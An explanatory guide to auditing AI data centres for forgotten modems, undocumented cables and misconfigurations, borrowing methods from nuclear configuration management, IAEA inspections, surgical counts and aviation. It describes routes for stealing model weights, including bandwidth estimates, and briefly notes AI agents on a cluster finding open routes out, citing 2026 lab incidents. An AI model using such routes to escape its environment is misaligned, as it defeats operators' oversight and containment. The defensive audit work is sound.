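# Auditing AI data centres for leftover hardware, undocumented connections and configuration gaps

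## What an unintended access path is and where one can sit in an AI cluster

An AI data centre is a building full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Its operator plans for people and data to enter and leave through guarded doors, firewalls and a small number of network links. Other routes come about by accident. For example, a contractor leaves a modem in a cabinet, an installer never changes the factory password on a management port, or a technician runs a cable and forgets to add it to the drawings. An audit for such routes compares the site with its documentation and investigates any differences. Nuclear plants, hospitals, airlines and navies have looked for things left behind or wrongly connected for much longer than AI companies have, and some of their methods can be used in data centres.

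### What stands in the hall

Accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), are the chips that do most AI computation. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes how they are usually arranged. A server holds four to eight accelerators, a rack (a tall steel cabinet) holds a few dozen servers, a pod joins several racks closely enough to train one model together, and another network connects the pods. Actual designs vary. In NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design from the largest maker of accelerators, a rack holds eight servers with eight accelerators each and draws about 225 kilowatts.

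Some racks contain no accelerators. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a small cluster whose racks stand in groups of three. The outer two hold the computing servers, and the middle one holds storage, network switches and the servers that manage the rest. Storage deserves an auditor's attention because it holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

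Several networks run side by side through these racks. The accelerator fabric is the fast internal network that lets accelerators work together on one job, and in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* each server has eight ports for it. A general network carries storage traffic and user logins, and connects to the outside, for instance to code repositories and data sources. Administrators use the management network to reach the switches, storage units, power strips, power shelves and management controllers. These controllers are small separate computers on the servers' boards that can control a server remotely even when its main system is off. NVIDIA recommends giving the management network its own link to the outside, so that administrators can still get in when the main link fails.

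An auditor has to establish at each site how separate these networks really are. NVIDIA describes the management network as physically and logically isolated, but in the same design, management traffic that leaves the racks travels over the shared general network as a virtual overlay. The previous year's design, NVIDIA (2025), put user and management traffic on one physical network and used settings to keep them apart. Where settings separate two networks, one wrong entry can connect them without any change to the cabling.

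An unintended access path can also sit in the facility systems, which are the networked controls for cooling, power, doors, cameras and fire protection. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) lists power distribution, cooling, lighting and security alongside the computing equipment. Facility systems often come from different suppliers than the computers, but NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* makes the customer responsible for providing a building management system that can be integrated with the cluster.

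### An example hall

From here on, the worked example is an invented hall with 1,250 servers and 10,000 accelerators. Each server has 8 accelerators and 11 network ports.

| Port | Per server | In the hall | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 8 | 10,000 | Other accelerators |
| General | 2 | 2,500 | Storage, users, outside links |
| Management | 1 | 1,250 | The management network |
| Total | 11 | 13,750 | |

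The size is realistic, since NVIDIA's reference design includes a configuration of 1,152 servers and 9,216 accelerators. The port count is somewhat simplified. NVIDIA's current server has two management controllers, each with its own connection, one for the server and one for a processor that handles its network traffic. ASRock Rack's version of the same generation has eight fabric ports, a slot for that network processor, one slower general port and remote management.

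The 13,750 ports are also only the server end of the cabling. NVIDIA's 1,152-server configuration needs 9,216 fabric cables from servers to switches and another 9,216 between switches. For 576 servers, the 2025 parts list has 69 management switches and 3,290 management cables. Each of those servers has three management controllers, so if each controller takes one cable, 1,728 cables go to servers and more than 1,500 go to other equipment. An auditor who checks only the servers' management ports would therefore cover about half of the management cables. Even if only one server port in a thousand is wrongly connected, the example hall has about 14 wrongly connected ports.

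### Who builds, owns, rents and services it

No single company knows the whole hall. NVIDIA's *Major Components* recommends power shelves from Delta, control servers that Dell has validated and power strips from Raritan, while certified partners supply the storage. NVIDIA leads the installation and first start-up, after which the customer owns and runs the cluster with continuing support from NVIDIA. If the customer later alters the system, for example to rent parts of it to several tenants, it does so at its own risk. The drawings are likely to stop matching the hall after such a change, because the company that made the original design no longer vouches for the altered system.

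In colocation, several companies rent space for their racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They also say that short-term local contractors often handle routine server swaps, and that landlords rarely tell tenants who else is on the floor.

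AI clusters are sometimes installed in older buildings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt AI data centre that is one of its operator's traditional air-cooled sites. A building that was used before may still contain cables, telephone lines and control boxes from that time, and the new cluster's drawings may not show them.

### The definition and the four kinds

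The American research organisation RAND (2024) compiled 38 ways of stealing the weights of a leading AI model and sorted them into nine categories. It consulted 32 experts and kept a method on the list if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

One of RAND's categories covers attacks that bypass the main security system altogether, by a path "not top of mind to the security team". Its three entries are wrong settings, extra copies of sensitive data, and alternative ways of logging in that nobody guards as well as the main one. This is the closest category on the list to unintended access paths. But RAND arranged its 38 entries by what an attacker does, and an auditor needs them arranged by what there is to find. Forgotten modems and cables missing from the drawings,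 for example, have no entries of their own.

A residual access path is a usable route into or out of a system that its owner does not intend or does not know about. The term is descriptive, and no standard defines it. A dead cable that ends in a ceiling does not count because it is not usable, though an auditor would still want to know why it is there. Routes out matter as much as routes in, since an attacker stealing model weights has to get them out of the system.

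Unintended access paths come in four kinds. The first is a leftover component, which is equipment that someone brought in for a job and never removed. In the example hall, a cooling contractor installs a cellular modem during construction to read pump data from the office, and leaves it switched on in its cabinet after the job ends.

Unsecured hardware is equipment that is meant to be in the data centre but has not been properly protected, such as a new server that goes into service with the factory password still on its management controller. RAND describes a similar lapse in software, in which hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a program that distributes work over many servers, open to the internet without a password. Organisational habits help such gaps persist. According to InfoQ (2026), companies often leave management controllers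 to the hardware team, outside the main security programme, and the usual monitoring software runs a layer above the controllers and may detect little of what happens there.

An undocumented connection is a live link that the facility's drawings do not show. For example, a technician might connect a management switch to a cooling-control switch during an outage and leave the link in place once the system is running again. RAND describes a similar case, in which staff under pressure to restore a critical service connect debugging devices to a system that was supposed to stay isolated. The period after an emergency repair is therefore a good time to inspect.

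A configuration gap is a setting that lets through traffic the owner meant to block, even though every cable is where it should be. For example, an installer might open a firewall for one software download and never close it. According to RAND, a misconfigured firewall at the American bank Capital One gave outsiders access to the bank account information of 80,000 customers in 2019.

These categories overlap. A forgotten modem with a factory password, for example, is both a leftover component and unsecured hardware. Separating them is still useful because they need different fixes: removing the modem, changing the password, documenting or unplugging the cable, or correcting the setting.

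Unintended paths can appear repeatedly even in networks built and tested for isolation. Many classified government networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside, and automatic tests check whether anything gets across anyway. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred on such networks about 300 times a year. That is one person's figure, and it is unclear whether it refers to each network or to all of them together, but even the lower reading means that isolation failed repeatedly.

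### What it is not

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a product and is present at every site that uses it, whereas a residual access path exists only at the site where it was left. A mistake in the management controller's firmware (the software built into the device) affects all 1,250 servers in the example hall, and a patch from the maker fixes it. If an installer skipped the password on one server, a patch won't help. The two problems can make each other worse. An unrecorded cable to a controller with flawed firmware exposes the flaw to people who should have no access to it. A security team at NVIDIA that examined widely used controller firmware warned that a compromised controller gives an attacker lasting access to every system it controls, and that this access is often very hard to detect.

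A backdoor differs from a residual access path in intent, since RAND uses the word for a flaw that someone deliberately builds into a security product or protocol. In the export version of the TETRA police radio standard, for example, a backdoor limited the encryption key to 32 bits. It became public in 2023, after 28 years. The term "residual access path" is better kept for what ordinary work leaves behind, although its definition, read literally, would also cover a spying device planted in a rack, which the owner neither intends nor knows of. A careful person with a good list can expect to find a contractor's forgotten modem, because nobody has hidden it. The same search can miss a planted device, which may look exactly like a part that belongs there. If an auditor finds an unexplained box, it is sensible to treat it as planted until someone can account for it.

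A side channel leaks information from equipment through its power use, radio emissions, heat or sound. Equipment emits these signals even when every cable and setting is correct, so comparing the hall with its drawings will not reveal them. According to RAND, many experts consider it infeasible to leak a full set of model weights this way because the weights are large and the channel is slow. An encryption key, however, is small enough to leak this way.

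### A support line in the contract but not on the drawing

Suppose the maker of the hall's cooling units has its own line into the building for remote support. The purchasing department agreed to the line and the maintenance contract describes it, but the network drawing doesn't show it. Is it a residual access path?

A better test of whether an owner knows of a route is whether it appears in the reference record, which is the inventory, drawings, cabling lists and approved settings against which an auditor compares the real site. By that test, the support line is an undocumented connection until someone draws it in, even though the company intended it and presumably knows its own contracts. The people who would watch the line's traffic, change its password or cut it in an emergency work from the drawing, so they would not know the line is there. NVIDIA's separate outside link for the management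 network is also a second way into the cluster, but it is part of the published design, and a site that has recorded it has no residual path there.

The auditor should also read the contract, because it defines the access the owner agreed to. If the contract covers only the cooling pumps but the line also reaches the management network, the extra access is a configuration gap. If the contract has ended, the router at the end of the line is a leftover component.

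Even a documented, authorised connection can be unsafe if it gives access to more than it should. In the breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first got into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used that contractor's access to Target's network to reach consumer data.

### Who could use such a path, and what is at stake

RAND grades attackers on five levels, up to the best-funded state operations, and eight of its 38 attack methods are probably beyond the lower three. By contrast, RAND judges that finding a neglected login route takes patience and method, but that using it should then be fairly easy if the owner has made the relevant mistake. A residual access path therefore lowers the skill an outsider needs, so it is worth looking for one even at a site that does not expect attacks from foreign intelligence services.

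People inside the organisation can already reach the equipment, and RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, came to agree that they are a significant source of risk. In a shared building, neighbouring tenants and visiting technicians can also get close to it. Shah and Feldman warn that such a person could plant a device or swap a component, though they cite no documented case from an AI data hall.

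An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands over many steps, is the newest potential user of an unintended access path. RAND's 2024 list covers people and states that want to steal a model. An agent running on the cluster is already inside its physical and network defences, and it may find an open route while working on something else. Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that this can happen.

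RAND covered the theft of weights but not sabotage. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers both. With input from 21 experts, it identifies three neglected techniques: side-channel attacks, tampering with hardware before delivery (including cables, cooling and power systems), and carrying the weights out over the main network, the management network or a covert channel. These are expert judgements, not counts of attacks. One of the criteria behind them is directly relevant to audits: responsibility for defence is spread over several vendors. For example, the cluster's supplier and the cooling contractor may each think the cable between a management switch and the cooling controls belongs to the other. Lava Labs' ranking of AI data-centre risks, reported by SecurityWeek, also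 lists the management network and the facility systems as separate entries.

IAPS counts the size of the weights, which run to terabytes, as an advantage for the defender because large files are hard to move unnoticed. That advantage shrinks if nobody is watching the route. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which a management port carrying one billion bits per second can move in about two and a quarter hours at full speed. A forgotten modem that uploads 50 million bits per second needs about 44 hours, which is still fast enough that an audit should list it.

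Sabotage requires much less data than theft. The management network reaches the controllers and the power equipment, so an intruder there may be able to stop a training run without copying anything. An intruder may also be able to stop one through the cooling controls. An AI agent could use a route in the other direction, from the cluster to systems that belong to somebody else. Door logs and cameras record people and would not detect this, so the auditor has to test what can be reached from the servers that run the agent.

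## The record an auditor compares the site against

An auditor can identify a cable as undocumented only by checking it against a record. If a site has no cabling list, every cable is undocumented, and the auditor learns nothing by finding another. If the site has three lists that disagree, a cable may appear in one and not in the others. Before walking the hall, the auditor therefore has to find out which documents and databases make up the reference record, who may change them and how much detail they hold. Detail matters because an entry that reads "servers: 1,250" would still match the example hall after someone had swapped fifty of the servers for different machines.

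### What the record holds

For the example hall, a usable record has five parts. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Example entry | What it lets an auditor notice |
|---|---|---|
| Asset register | Serial number, model, rack 31, position 4, owner | A server that someone swapped for another of the same model |
| Hardware bill of materials | This model has 8 accelerators, 11 network ports and 1 management controller | A part that does not belong in this model |
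| Cabling and port map | Rack 31, server 4, management port to switch M7, port 12 | A link between two networks that should not meet |
| Approved firmware and settings | Controller firmware version, factory account switched off | An old version, or a password nobody changed |
| Change log | Temporary link from switch M7 to a cooling switch, remove by 6 March | The same link still in place in April |

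The asset register shows which servers are in the hall. A hardware bill of materials is the parts list for one server model, down to circuit boards, network cards and storage drives. One list can cover all 1,250 servers if they are the same model and someone records any different parts installed during repairs. Without this list, an auditor who opens a server and sees a small board next to the network card can't tell whether the maker put it there.

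Vendors sometimes change a component's materials, design or firmware without changing its model number, according to the US Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the department's nuclear sites. The bill of materials should therefore list board revisions as well as model numbers, and the list of approved firmware should give exact versions.

The standard also recommends labels that identify the system and the type of component, such as SW-MOV-91, over bare numbers such as 135711317. A person standing at a rack can then see that a tag meant for a storage switch is hanging on a management switch.

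The department lets sites leave things like restroom plumbing and a shed for yard tools out of the register, but it suggests considering equipment that stands near something important and could affect it. For an access audit, a sensible test is whether a device can carry data, so a networked door sensor belongs on the register even if the site could do without it for a week. A record this complete also shows the ways into the hall, so the operator should restrict who can read it.

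### Requirements, documents and plant

The nuclear industry uses the term "configuration management" for the upkeep of such a record. Under the Department of Energy's standard, its aim is to make the design requirements, the documents and the physical plant agree, and keep them in agreement for the life of the facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, draws the same idea as a triangle in *Application of Configuration Management in Nuclear Power Plants*, with corners labelled "What needs to be there", "What is actually there" and "What we say is there".

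Any two of the requirements, the documents and the plant can disagree. Suppose the example hall has a rule that the management network must never connect to the cooling controls, but the approved drawing shows a cable between them. If the cable is installed as drawn, an auditor who compares only the drawing with the floor would pass it, even though the drawing breaks the rule. If the drawing correctly shows no cable but a technician has added one, the plant doesn't match the document. And if a rule requires a new password on every management controller and one still has the factory password, the plant breaks the requirement, whether or not any drawing covers passwords.

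The Department of Energy divides the work of keeping design requirements, documentation and physical equipment consistent into design control, work control, change control, document control and assessments. Change control probably matters most for access paths. The department counts any alteration as a change, even a temporary one, and considers it critical to identify every way changes come about, because a site can't control a kind of change it has overlooked. In a data hall, the overlooked kinds might include a manufacturer's engineer replacing a board, a cooling contractor updating a controller, or a security team adding a camera.

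Records lag behind changes to the site even when everyone follows the rules. The department therefore recommends limiting how many approved changes can accumulate before someone revises the drawing. It also wants the drawings operators depend on updated before the system goes back into service.

Handover between companies is another weak point in the record. The IAEA notes that owners of nuclear plants bought "turn-key" (complete and ready to run) probably never received all the design documents. The Department of Energy requires contracts to name who is responsible for the configuration at every moment, including when one contractor takes over from another. AI clusters are also handed from one company to another after the first start-up, so an auditor should ask for the handover date and look closely at work done in the weeks around it.

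Nuclear plants provide some evidence of how often records stop matching equipment. The IAEA says the most common event of this kind is a mismatch between a drawing and an installed component, and it warns that after several years of operation and modification, managers may no longer be sure that the documents reflect the plant. An earlier IAEA document (2003) estimated that on average 25 per cent of the events in its incident reporting system could be due to configuration errors or deficiencies. That is a tentative estimate, and it covers reported incidents, so it doesn't show what fraction of drawings are wrong. These problems occur even though nuclear plants have regulators and full-time document staff. Data-centre operators replace servers far more often than reactor owners replace pumps, so their records have more chances to become outdated.

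### How a walkdown is done

A walkdown is an inspection on foot in which an auditor compares each piece of installed equipment with the reference record. The Department of Energy provides a model procedure that a site can adapt.

Before inspecting the site, the team picks one system, decides which characteristics of each component to record, and gets the latest approved drawings from the office that controls them. It then gets permission from the supervisor on shift. The team needs at least two people experienced in reading the drawings.

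At each component, one person copies the manufacturer, model, serial number and other details from the nameplate onto a data sheet. A second person then reads the same nameplate. If a valve is overhead, both climb the ladder, because one person calling numbers down to the other does not count as a second check. Both sign the sheet.

They also compare the drawing with what they see, correct it by hand where it is wrong, and highlight each part they have covered. They don't turn valves, flip switches or open energised cabinets, which only authorised staff may do. They write down anything odd, such as missing tags, bare cable ends, debris and unauthorised temporary modifications. The coordinator receives the sheets and drawings at the end of each day, and quality-control staff inspect some of the work as it happens.

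Most of this carries over to a data hall. The data sheet for a server would list its rack position, serial number and model, which ports have cables in them, and what the label on each cable says. If a team of two needs five minutes per server, the 1,250 servers would take about 104 hours, or thirteen working days, not counting the switches. The department allows a representative sample for checks of this kind. Because of the rule about energised cabinets, however, a walkdown of a running hall covers only the outsides of the servers. Comparing the insides with the bill of materials has to wait until someone can shut a server down and open it. Tracing a cable from end to end needs further methods, as do the cyber-security walkdowns that nuclear plants have developed.

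A walkdown produces a set of "as-found" drawings. The department distinguishes these from "as-built" drawings, which staff have checked against both the plant and the design requirements. An as-found drawing can therefore include a cable that an auditor has pencilled in before anyone has decided whether it should be there.

### Settling a mismatch

The IAEA sets out the decision as a series of questions about whether the requirements, the plant or the documents need to change. At the end, someone records the conclusion and why the resulting configuration is acceptable.

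For example, a technician may have left an undocumented link between a management switch and a cooling-control switch. If the cooling team now relies on it for alarms, the operator has to review the rule that keeps the two networks apart and decide whether to relax it before anyone changes the drawing. If nobody needs the link, an authorised technician removes it under a work order and the drawing stays the same. If the operator had already approved the link and the draughtsman forgot to add it, only the drawing changes.

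Correcting the drawing is nearly always the easiest of these outcomes. This is a problem for an auditor looking for access paths, because it turns an unexplained cable into a documented one without anybody having asked what it is for. The Department of Energy's procedure partly guards against this by recommending a technical review to establish whether the plant or the document is right, and by requiring the site to specify who may approve the answer. A data centre could also bar whoever made a connection from approving it.

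An old building may have no drawing to correct. The department suggests searching archives first, then recalculating what is missing or interviewing people who know the equipment. It advises against spending money to recover information that isn't critical. For a converted data centre, the critical information would include every line that enters from outside.

### Declarations that an outsider checks

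A nuclear site carries out these walkdowns mainly for its own benefit, so its staff have little reason to deceive themselves. IAEA safeguards inspectors have a harder job because they check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and a state that was doing so would have a strong reason to give them a false account.

The process starts with a declaration. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the state fills in a design information questionnaire for each facility, covering its layout, where nuclear material sits and how it moves, and how the operator accounts for it. The agency asks for preliminary information as soon as someone decides to build, and for further details during design and construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Information Questionnaire*, the American version of the form, also serves as a checklist. The British regulator's version,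 ONR's *Critical and Sub-Critical Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026), begins with separate questions about the legally responsible owner and operator, which would also be useful in a shared data centre.

The agency first checks whether the state's papers include everything relevant. It then uses them to draw up an essential equipment list of items that could affect what the facility can do. Next, in a step called design information verification, inspectors visit the building and compare it with the declaration. Starting early lets inspectors see pipes and ducts before walls and concrete cover them. For a data hall, the essential equipment list might include the outside links, the storage units that hold model weights and the switches that join one network to another.

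One visit is not enough, because a building that matched its declaration when it opened may not match it five years later. Through decommissioning, the state has to update the questionnaire when it plans a relevant modification or significantly changes the design or operating practice. The agency also routinely repeats its checks. Between July 2021 and June 2022, it carried out 676 design information verifications and 2,262 inspections, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace.

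This method is known to miss things that operators don't declare. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of nuclear inspections and found that a system built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then greatly strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure since. Inspectors now also receive tips from national intelligence agencies and can investigate suspected undeclared sites. A data-centre auditor has no spies or satellites, and an operator who lists four rooms may well have a fifth.

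### Record to floor, floor to record

An auditor can take each entry in the record and look for the item on site, or take each item on site and look for its entry. Accountants who check warehouse stock do both.

Suppose the register of the example hall lists 1,250 servers. Since the last update, one of them has gone back to its manufacturer for repair, and an engineer has set up a test server in a spare position at the end of a row. Nobody logged either change. A count still gives 1,250, which matches the register, so counting reveals neither change.

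In the record-to-floor test, two auditors visit the 1,250 listed positions and look for each serial number. They find 1,249 and report one missing. They don't find the test server because its position is not on their list, and checking every line twice would not help. In the floor-to-record test, they go down each row, read the serial number of whatever is there and look it up. They find entries for 1,249 servers but not for the test server.

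The same reasoning holds for any extra device. The first test finds recorded items that are missing from the floor, and the second finds items on the floor that are missing from the record. Only the second test can find an unrecorded modem, cable or server.

The record-to-floor test is still worth doing. The missing server's storage drives are gone too, and a missing storage unit may have held model weights. An item missing from its listed position may also be plugged in somewhere else.

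For cables, the two tests differ in which ports an auditor checks. Suppose a management switch has 48 ports and the port map lists 40 cables. An auditor working from record to floor confirms that those 40 are in place and stops, missing a 41st cable that runs from one of the other eight ports to the cooling controls. An auditor working from floor to record would find it, because that test covers every port, including those with no cable listed.

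The nuclear walkdown team records the components on the drawings and also checks that the drawings show all the components. It highlights the drawing as it goes, but a fully highlighted drawing proves only that somebody has visited everything on it. To track the second check, auditors have to mark the equipment itself, for instance by putting a numbered sticker on each device once they have found its entry in the record. Any device without a sticker at the end was either overlooked or has no entry that the auditors could find.

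### When the record itself is wrong

Both tests compare the hall with a record that the operator wrote. That record may contain mistakes, such as a port map that a technician copied from the next rack. Worse, an operator with something to hide could add the extra device to the register, and the device would then pass both tests. The IAEA lists falsified records among the concealment methods its inspectors have to expect.

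The same result can also arise innocently. Many operators fill their asset registers with software that scans the network and records every device that responds. Such a register will match the network almost perfectly because it was copied from the network, and even a forgotten test server will have an entry. This is why the third corner of the triangle matters. For a sample of entries, an auditor should ask who approved the device and what it is for, and treat an entry without an answer as a finding.

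To catch a deliberate falsehood in the record, the auditor needs evidence written by someone other than the people who compiled it. Purchase orders and delivery notes are a good start, preferably the supplier's copies. Suppose delivery notes show that 1,262 servers arrived, shipping papers show that 7 went back to the manufacturer permanently, and 3 are in the spares store. The racks should then hold 1,252. If the register lists 1,250 and both floor tests match it, two servers are somewhere the auditor hasn't inspected.

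A network switch keeps a table of the hardware addresses that have recently sent traffic through each of its ports, and the auditor can compare this table with the port map. An address that matches nothing on the register belongs to an unlisted device. The table omits devices that haven't sent traffic recently. The administrators who maintain the port map usually control the switches too, so the auditor should at least watch them export the table.

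Power readings are harder to dispute, especially if the meter belongs to the landlord or the electricity company. In a rack of eight servers, a ninth running at full load would add an eighth to the reading. On a meter for the whole hall, it would add less than 0.1 per cent, too little to distinguish from normal changes in workload. The auditor therefore needs to know each rack's power reading and what the rack was doing at the time.

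*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar on a larger scale. To check whether a state has accounted for all the computing in its known data centres, inspectors would add up the declared uses and compare the sum with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. The paper lists predicting an AI workload's power use as a problem that still needs research, so the method is not yet available to auditors.

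These sources help only if they are independent. If a clerk typed the asset register from the delivery notes, a match between the two shows only that the clerk copied them correctly. A supplier's invoice, a landlord's meter reading and a switch table exported in front of the auditor come from three different places, so an operator would need help from other companies to falsify all of them.

Even then, some devices appear in none of these records. The cooling contractor bought its own modem, so the operator has no purchase order for it. The modem draws perhaps ten watts, too little to stand out on a rack or hall meter. If the contractor wired it straight to the pump controller, its data goes out over the cellular network without passing through a switch, and an auditor can find the modem only by looking inside the cabinet.

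## Preventing things from being left behind: surgery, aviation and nuclear maintenance

Someone at the door could have written down the cooling contractor's modem in a few seconds on the day it was brought in. Surgical teams, aircraft engineers and nuclear maintenance crews keep this kind of record of what goes into a patient, an engine or a pipe, and account for each item before closing up. The evidence for their methods comes from operating theatres, hangars and reactors, so applying them to a data hall is an inference throughout this section.

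### Surgical counts

Operating teams count sponges (gauze pads that soak up blood), needles and instruments. According to *Surgical counting*, at least two people should do this, one in sterile clothing at the operating table and one outside the sterile area. They count when items come into use and again at the end. If the totals differ, they recount and can then take an X-ray before the surgeon closes the wound.

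Egorova, Moskowitz, Gelijns and colleagues (2008), in *Managing the prevention of retained surgical instruments*, measured how well counting works, using records of 153,263 operations. About one operation in 7,000 involved a retained item, meaning one that was left in the patient or would have been if nobody had caught it. The final count disagreed with the earlier one in 1,062 operations. These mismatches detected 77 per cent of the retained items (the sensitivity of counting), but only 1.6 per cent of mismatches meant that an item was inside the patient (the positive predictive value).

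The approximate numbers behind these rates can be worked out.

| Final count | Item inside | Nothing inside |
|---|---|---|
| Did not match | 17 | 1,045 |
| Matched | 5 | 152,196 |

Most mismatched counts were false alarms because retained items are so rare. They were still worth investigating, because a mismatch raised the odds of a retained item 113-fold, according to *Counting surgical sponges and instruments can prevent some being left*, a US government summary of the study. A matching count lowered the chance of a retained item from about 1 in 7,000 to about 1 in 30,000, which is useful evidence but not proof that nothing was left inside the patient.

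Noticing a mismatch didn't always solve the problem either. Counting prevented only 54 per cent of retained items, about 12 of the 22, so in about five operations the team had a warning and the item was still left in the patient.

Counting looks much worse in research cited by *Bar-coding Surgical Sponges To Improve Safety* (Greenberg, Diaz-Flores and colleagues, 2008), in which 72 to 88 per cent of retained items followed a count that staff believed was correct. One likely reason is that those studies started with items left in patients, and so excluded the ones that counting had caught in time. In the data of Egorova and colleagues, about half of the ten items left in patients followed a matching count. That is still below 72 per cent, but ten items are too few for a firm comparison.

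A count can match even when something is still inside the patient. Two mistakes can cancel out, for instance when a nurse counts one sponge twice and another is missing. An item may also break and leave a piece behind. *Retained fragmented Raytec gauze eluding an alleged correct postoperative count* (Lizwan and Pang, 2025) describes a heart operation after which every count was correct, but an X-ray showed two strands of gauze marker, 3 and 2 centimetres long, still in the patient's chest. A count also can't reveal an item that nobody counted on the way in.

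Data halls may have very different rates from surgery. Suppose that one maintenance job in 50 leaves a device behind and that a log at the door works as well as a surgical count. Out of 1,000 jobs, 20 would leave a device behind. The log would catch about 15 of these, miss about 5 and raise about 8 false alarms. Two-thirds of the alarms would be real, but about one in 200 jobs with a matching log would still have left a device behind. An auditor should therefore ask how many mismatches the site has had and what caused them, instead of relying on the surgical figures.

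### Bar codes, radio tags and X-rays

Greenberg and colleagues tested whether bar codes improve sponge counts. They randomly assigned 300 planned operations at a Boston hospital to hand counting alone or to hand counting with a scanner. Every sponge had its own code, but only the scanner teams scanned them, once when they came into use and again when they came out.

The scanner teams found 32 sponge discrepancies, and the other teams found 13. In one case, a technologist started to recount three sponges that were already in the total, and the scanner flagged the duplicates. Three misplaced sponges were inside patients, all in the scanner group, and the teams found them before the patients left the room.

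The scanner's maker funded the trial, which was too small to show whether scanning reduces the number of sponges left in patients. Scanning also increased the time spent counting sponges from 2.4 to 5.3 minutes per operation, and teams abandoned it in five operations for lack of time. Staff in both groups were about equally confident (97 to 98 per cent) that no sponge remained, although the hand counters had probably missed discrepancies. An auditor should likewise give little weight to a maintenance crew's assurance that it left nothing behind.

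*The frequency and significance of discrepancies in the surgical count* (2008) examines hand counting in more detail. Trained observers watched 148 operations and saw at least one discrepancy in 19 of them. Of the 29 discrepancies, 59 per cent involved a misplaced item and 38 per cent were paperwork errors. Each took 13 minutes on average to resolve. The number of operations and the time spent counting match those of the hand-counting group in the bar-code trial, so these are probably the same operations and not independent evidence.

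A wand or a mat under the patient can detect a radio-tagged sponge even if nobody counted the sponges. *Retained surgical sponges* summarises a study of 2,148 emergency operations in which staff skipped the count 45.5 per cent of the time. The tags prevented 11 retained sponges, and none stayed in a patient. Tags also avoid the small errors that build up over a long count. In *Evaluation of radiofrequency electronic system in intraoperative monitoring of surgical textiles*, people counting by hand got the total wrong in 4 of 35 tests, even though they detected 99.7 per cent of individual pads. The radio system made no errors on 1,070 pads.

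A hospital can choose to buy only tagged sponges. A data-centre operator can tag its own laptops and USB drives, but a contractor's modem won't have a tag unless someone attaches one at the door.

X-rays can find untagged items, but they often miss small ones. *Risk factors and preventive strategies for unintentionally retained surgical sharps* reports that X-rays during surgery miss 10 to 30 per cent of retained items. They are almost useless for very fine needles. In *A needle in a haystack*, a human cadaver study, fewer than 4 per cent of participants spotted a size 8-0 needle on the image, and nobody spotted the finest, size 10-0.

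Radiologists are better at finding a missing surgical item if they know what it looks like and where it is likely to be. An item log for a data hall should therefore include a photograph of each item and the place it was used, because an entry such as "one USB drive" is too vague to help a searcher much.

### A tool left in an aircraft engine

Some aircraft workshops hang their tools on a shadow board, a panel painted with the outline of each tool, so that a missing tool is obvious. At the Los Angeles maintenance facility of the Australian airline Qantas, engineers use tools from a shared store rather than their own. They sign out each tool against a name and an aircraft, and a daily list shows which tools have not been returned.

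This system failed in December 2023, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in *Foreign object debris event involving Airbus A380, VH-OQI* (2024). Engineers inspecting an engine used a 1.25-metre nylon rod to turn its compressor by hand. The engineer who had signed for the rod went to a medical appointment at 1 p.m. and then had three days off. The next shift used the rod without signing for it and left it in the engine. That evening, two engineers looked into the engine inlet, one with a torch and one without, and neither saw the rod. A third carried out the required independent inspection without checking the inlet.

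The store's list showed the rod as missing on all three days of the maintenance visit. On the first evening, an engineer phoned the person who had signed for it, learned that it had still been in use at 1 p.m., and told the store but did nothing more. On the second day, nobody emailed the list to the engineers. On the third, the store sent it, and a manager reminded the engineer who was about to release the aircraft to follow the lost-tool procedure. That engineer didn't open the list, thinking the missing item was a larger tool that nobody could have overlooked on the aircraft, and signed the release. The aircraft made 34 flights before engineers found the rod on 1 January 2024. The rod had not damaged the engine.

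Under Qantas's lost-tool procedure, staff must search thoroughly and tell a supervisor at once. If the tool went missing in a critical area, such as an engine, the supervisor and the service engineer decide whether to release the aircraft after the search, even if the tool is still missing, or ground it until someone finds the tool. A follow-up task on the aircraft's record then warns engineers at other airports. After three months, the airline considers the tool lost and archives its entry.

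In late December, engineers in Sydney asked for the missing-tool report to be removed because it was hindering another release. The Sydney store marked the rod "Ready for Issue" while it was still in the engine, and the Los Angeles store later changed this to "Quarantined". An auditor of a data hall's item log should ask who can close an entry, and look closely at entries closed just before a deadline.

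Shift changes were part of the problem at Qantas, and they cause trouble in surgery too. Egorova and colleagues found more count discrepancies when more nursing teams were involved, and the observers of the 148 operations found more after staff changes. A Qantas service engineer told the ATSB that each shift should return its tools so that the next can sign for them. Data hall staff could do the same with service laptops and test accounts, so that one person on site is always responsible for each.

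### Exclusion zones in nuclear plants

Nuclear crews also control the space around the work to keep out "foreign material", their term for anything that does not belong in a system. The IAEA recommends marking out a control area around the equipment before anyone opens it. The area should be as small as practical and have a single entrance if possible. Workers take in only what they will use and leave packaging outside. A log records the tools, materials and people that go in and out, and the crew reconciles it before closing the system. The IAEA notes that some people call this a "sponge count", after the surgical practice. If an item is missing or someone finds one that is not in the log, the crew has to report and resolve the discrepancy.

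In a data hall, a control area around one row of racks would be more practical than one around all 1,250 servers.

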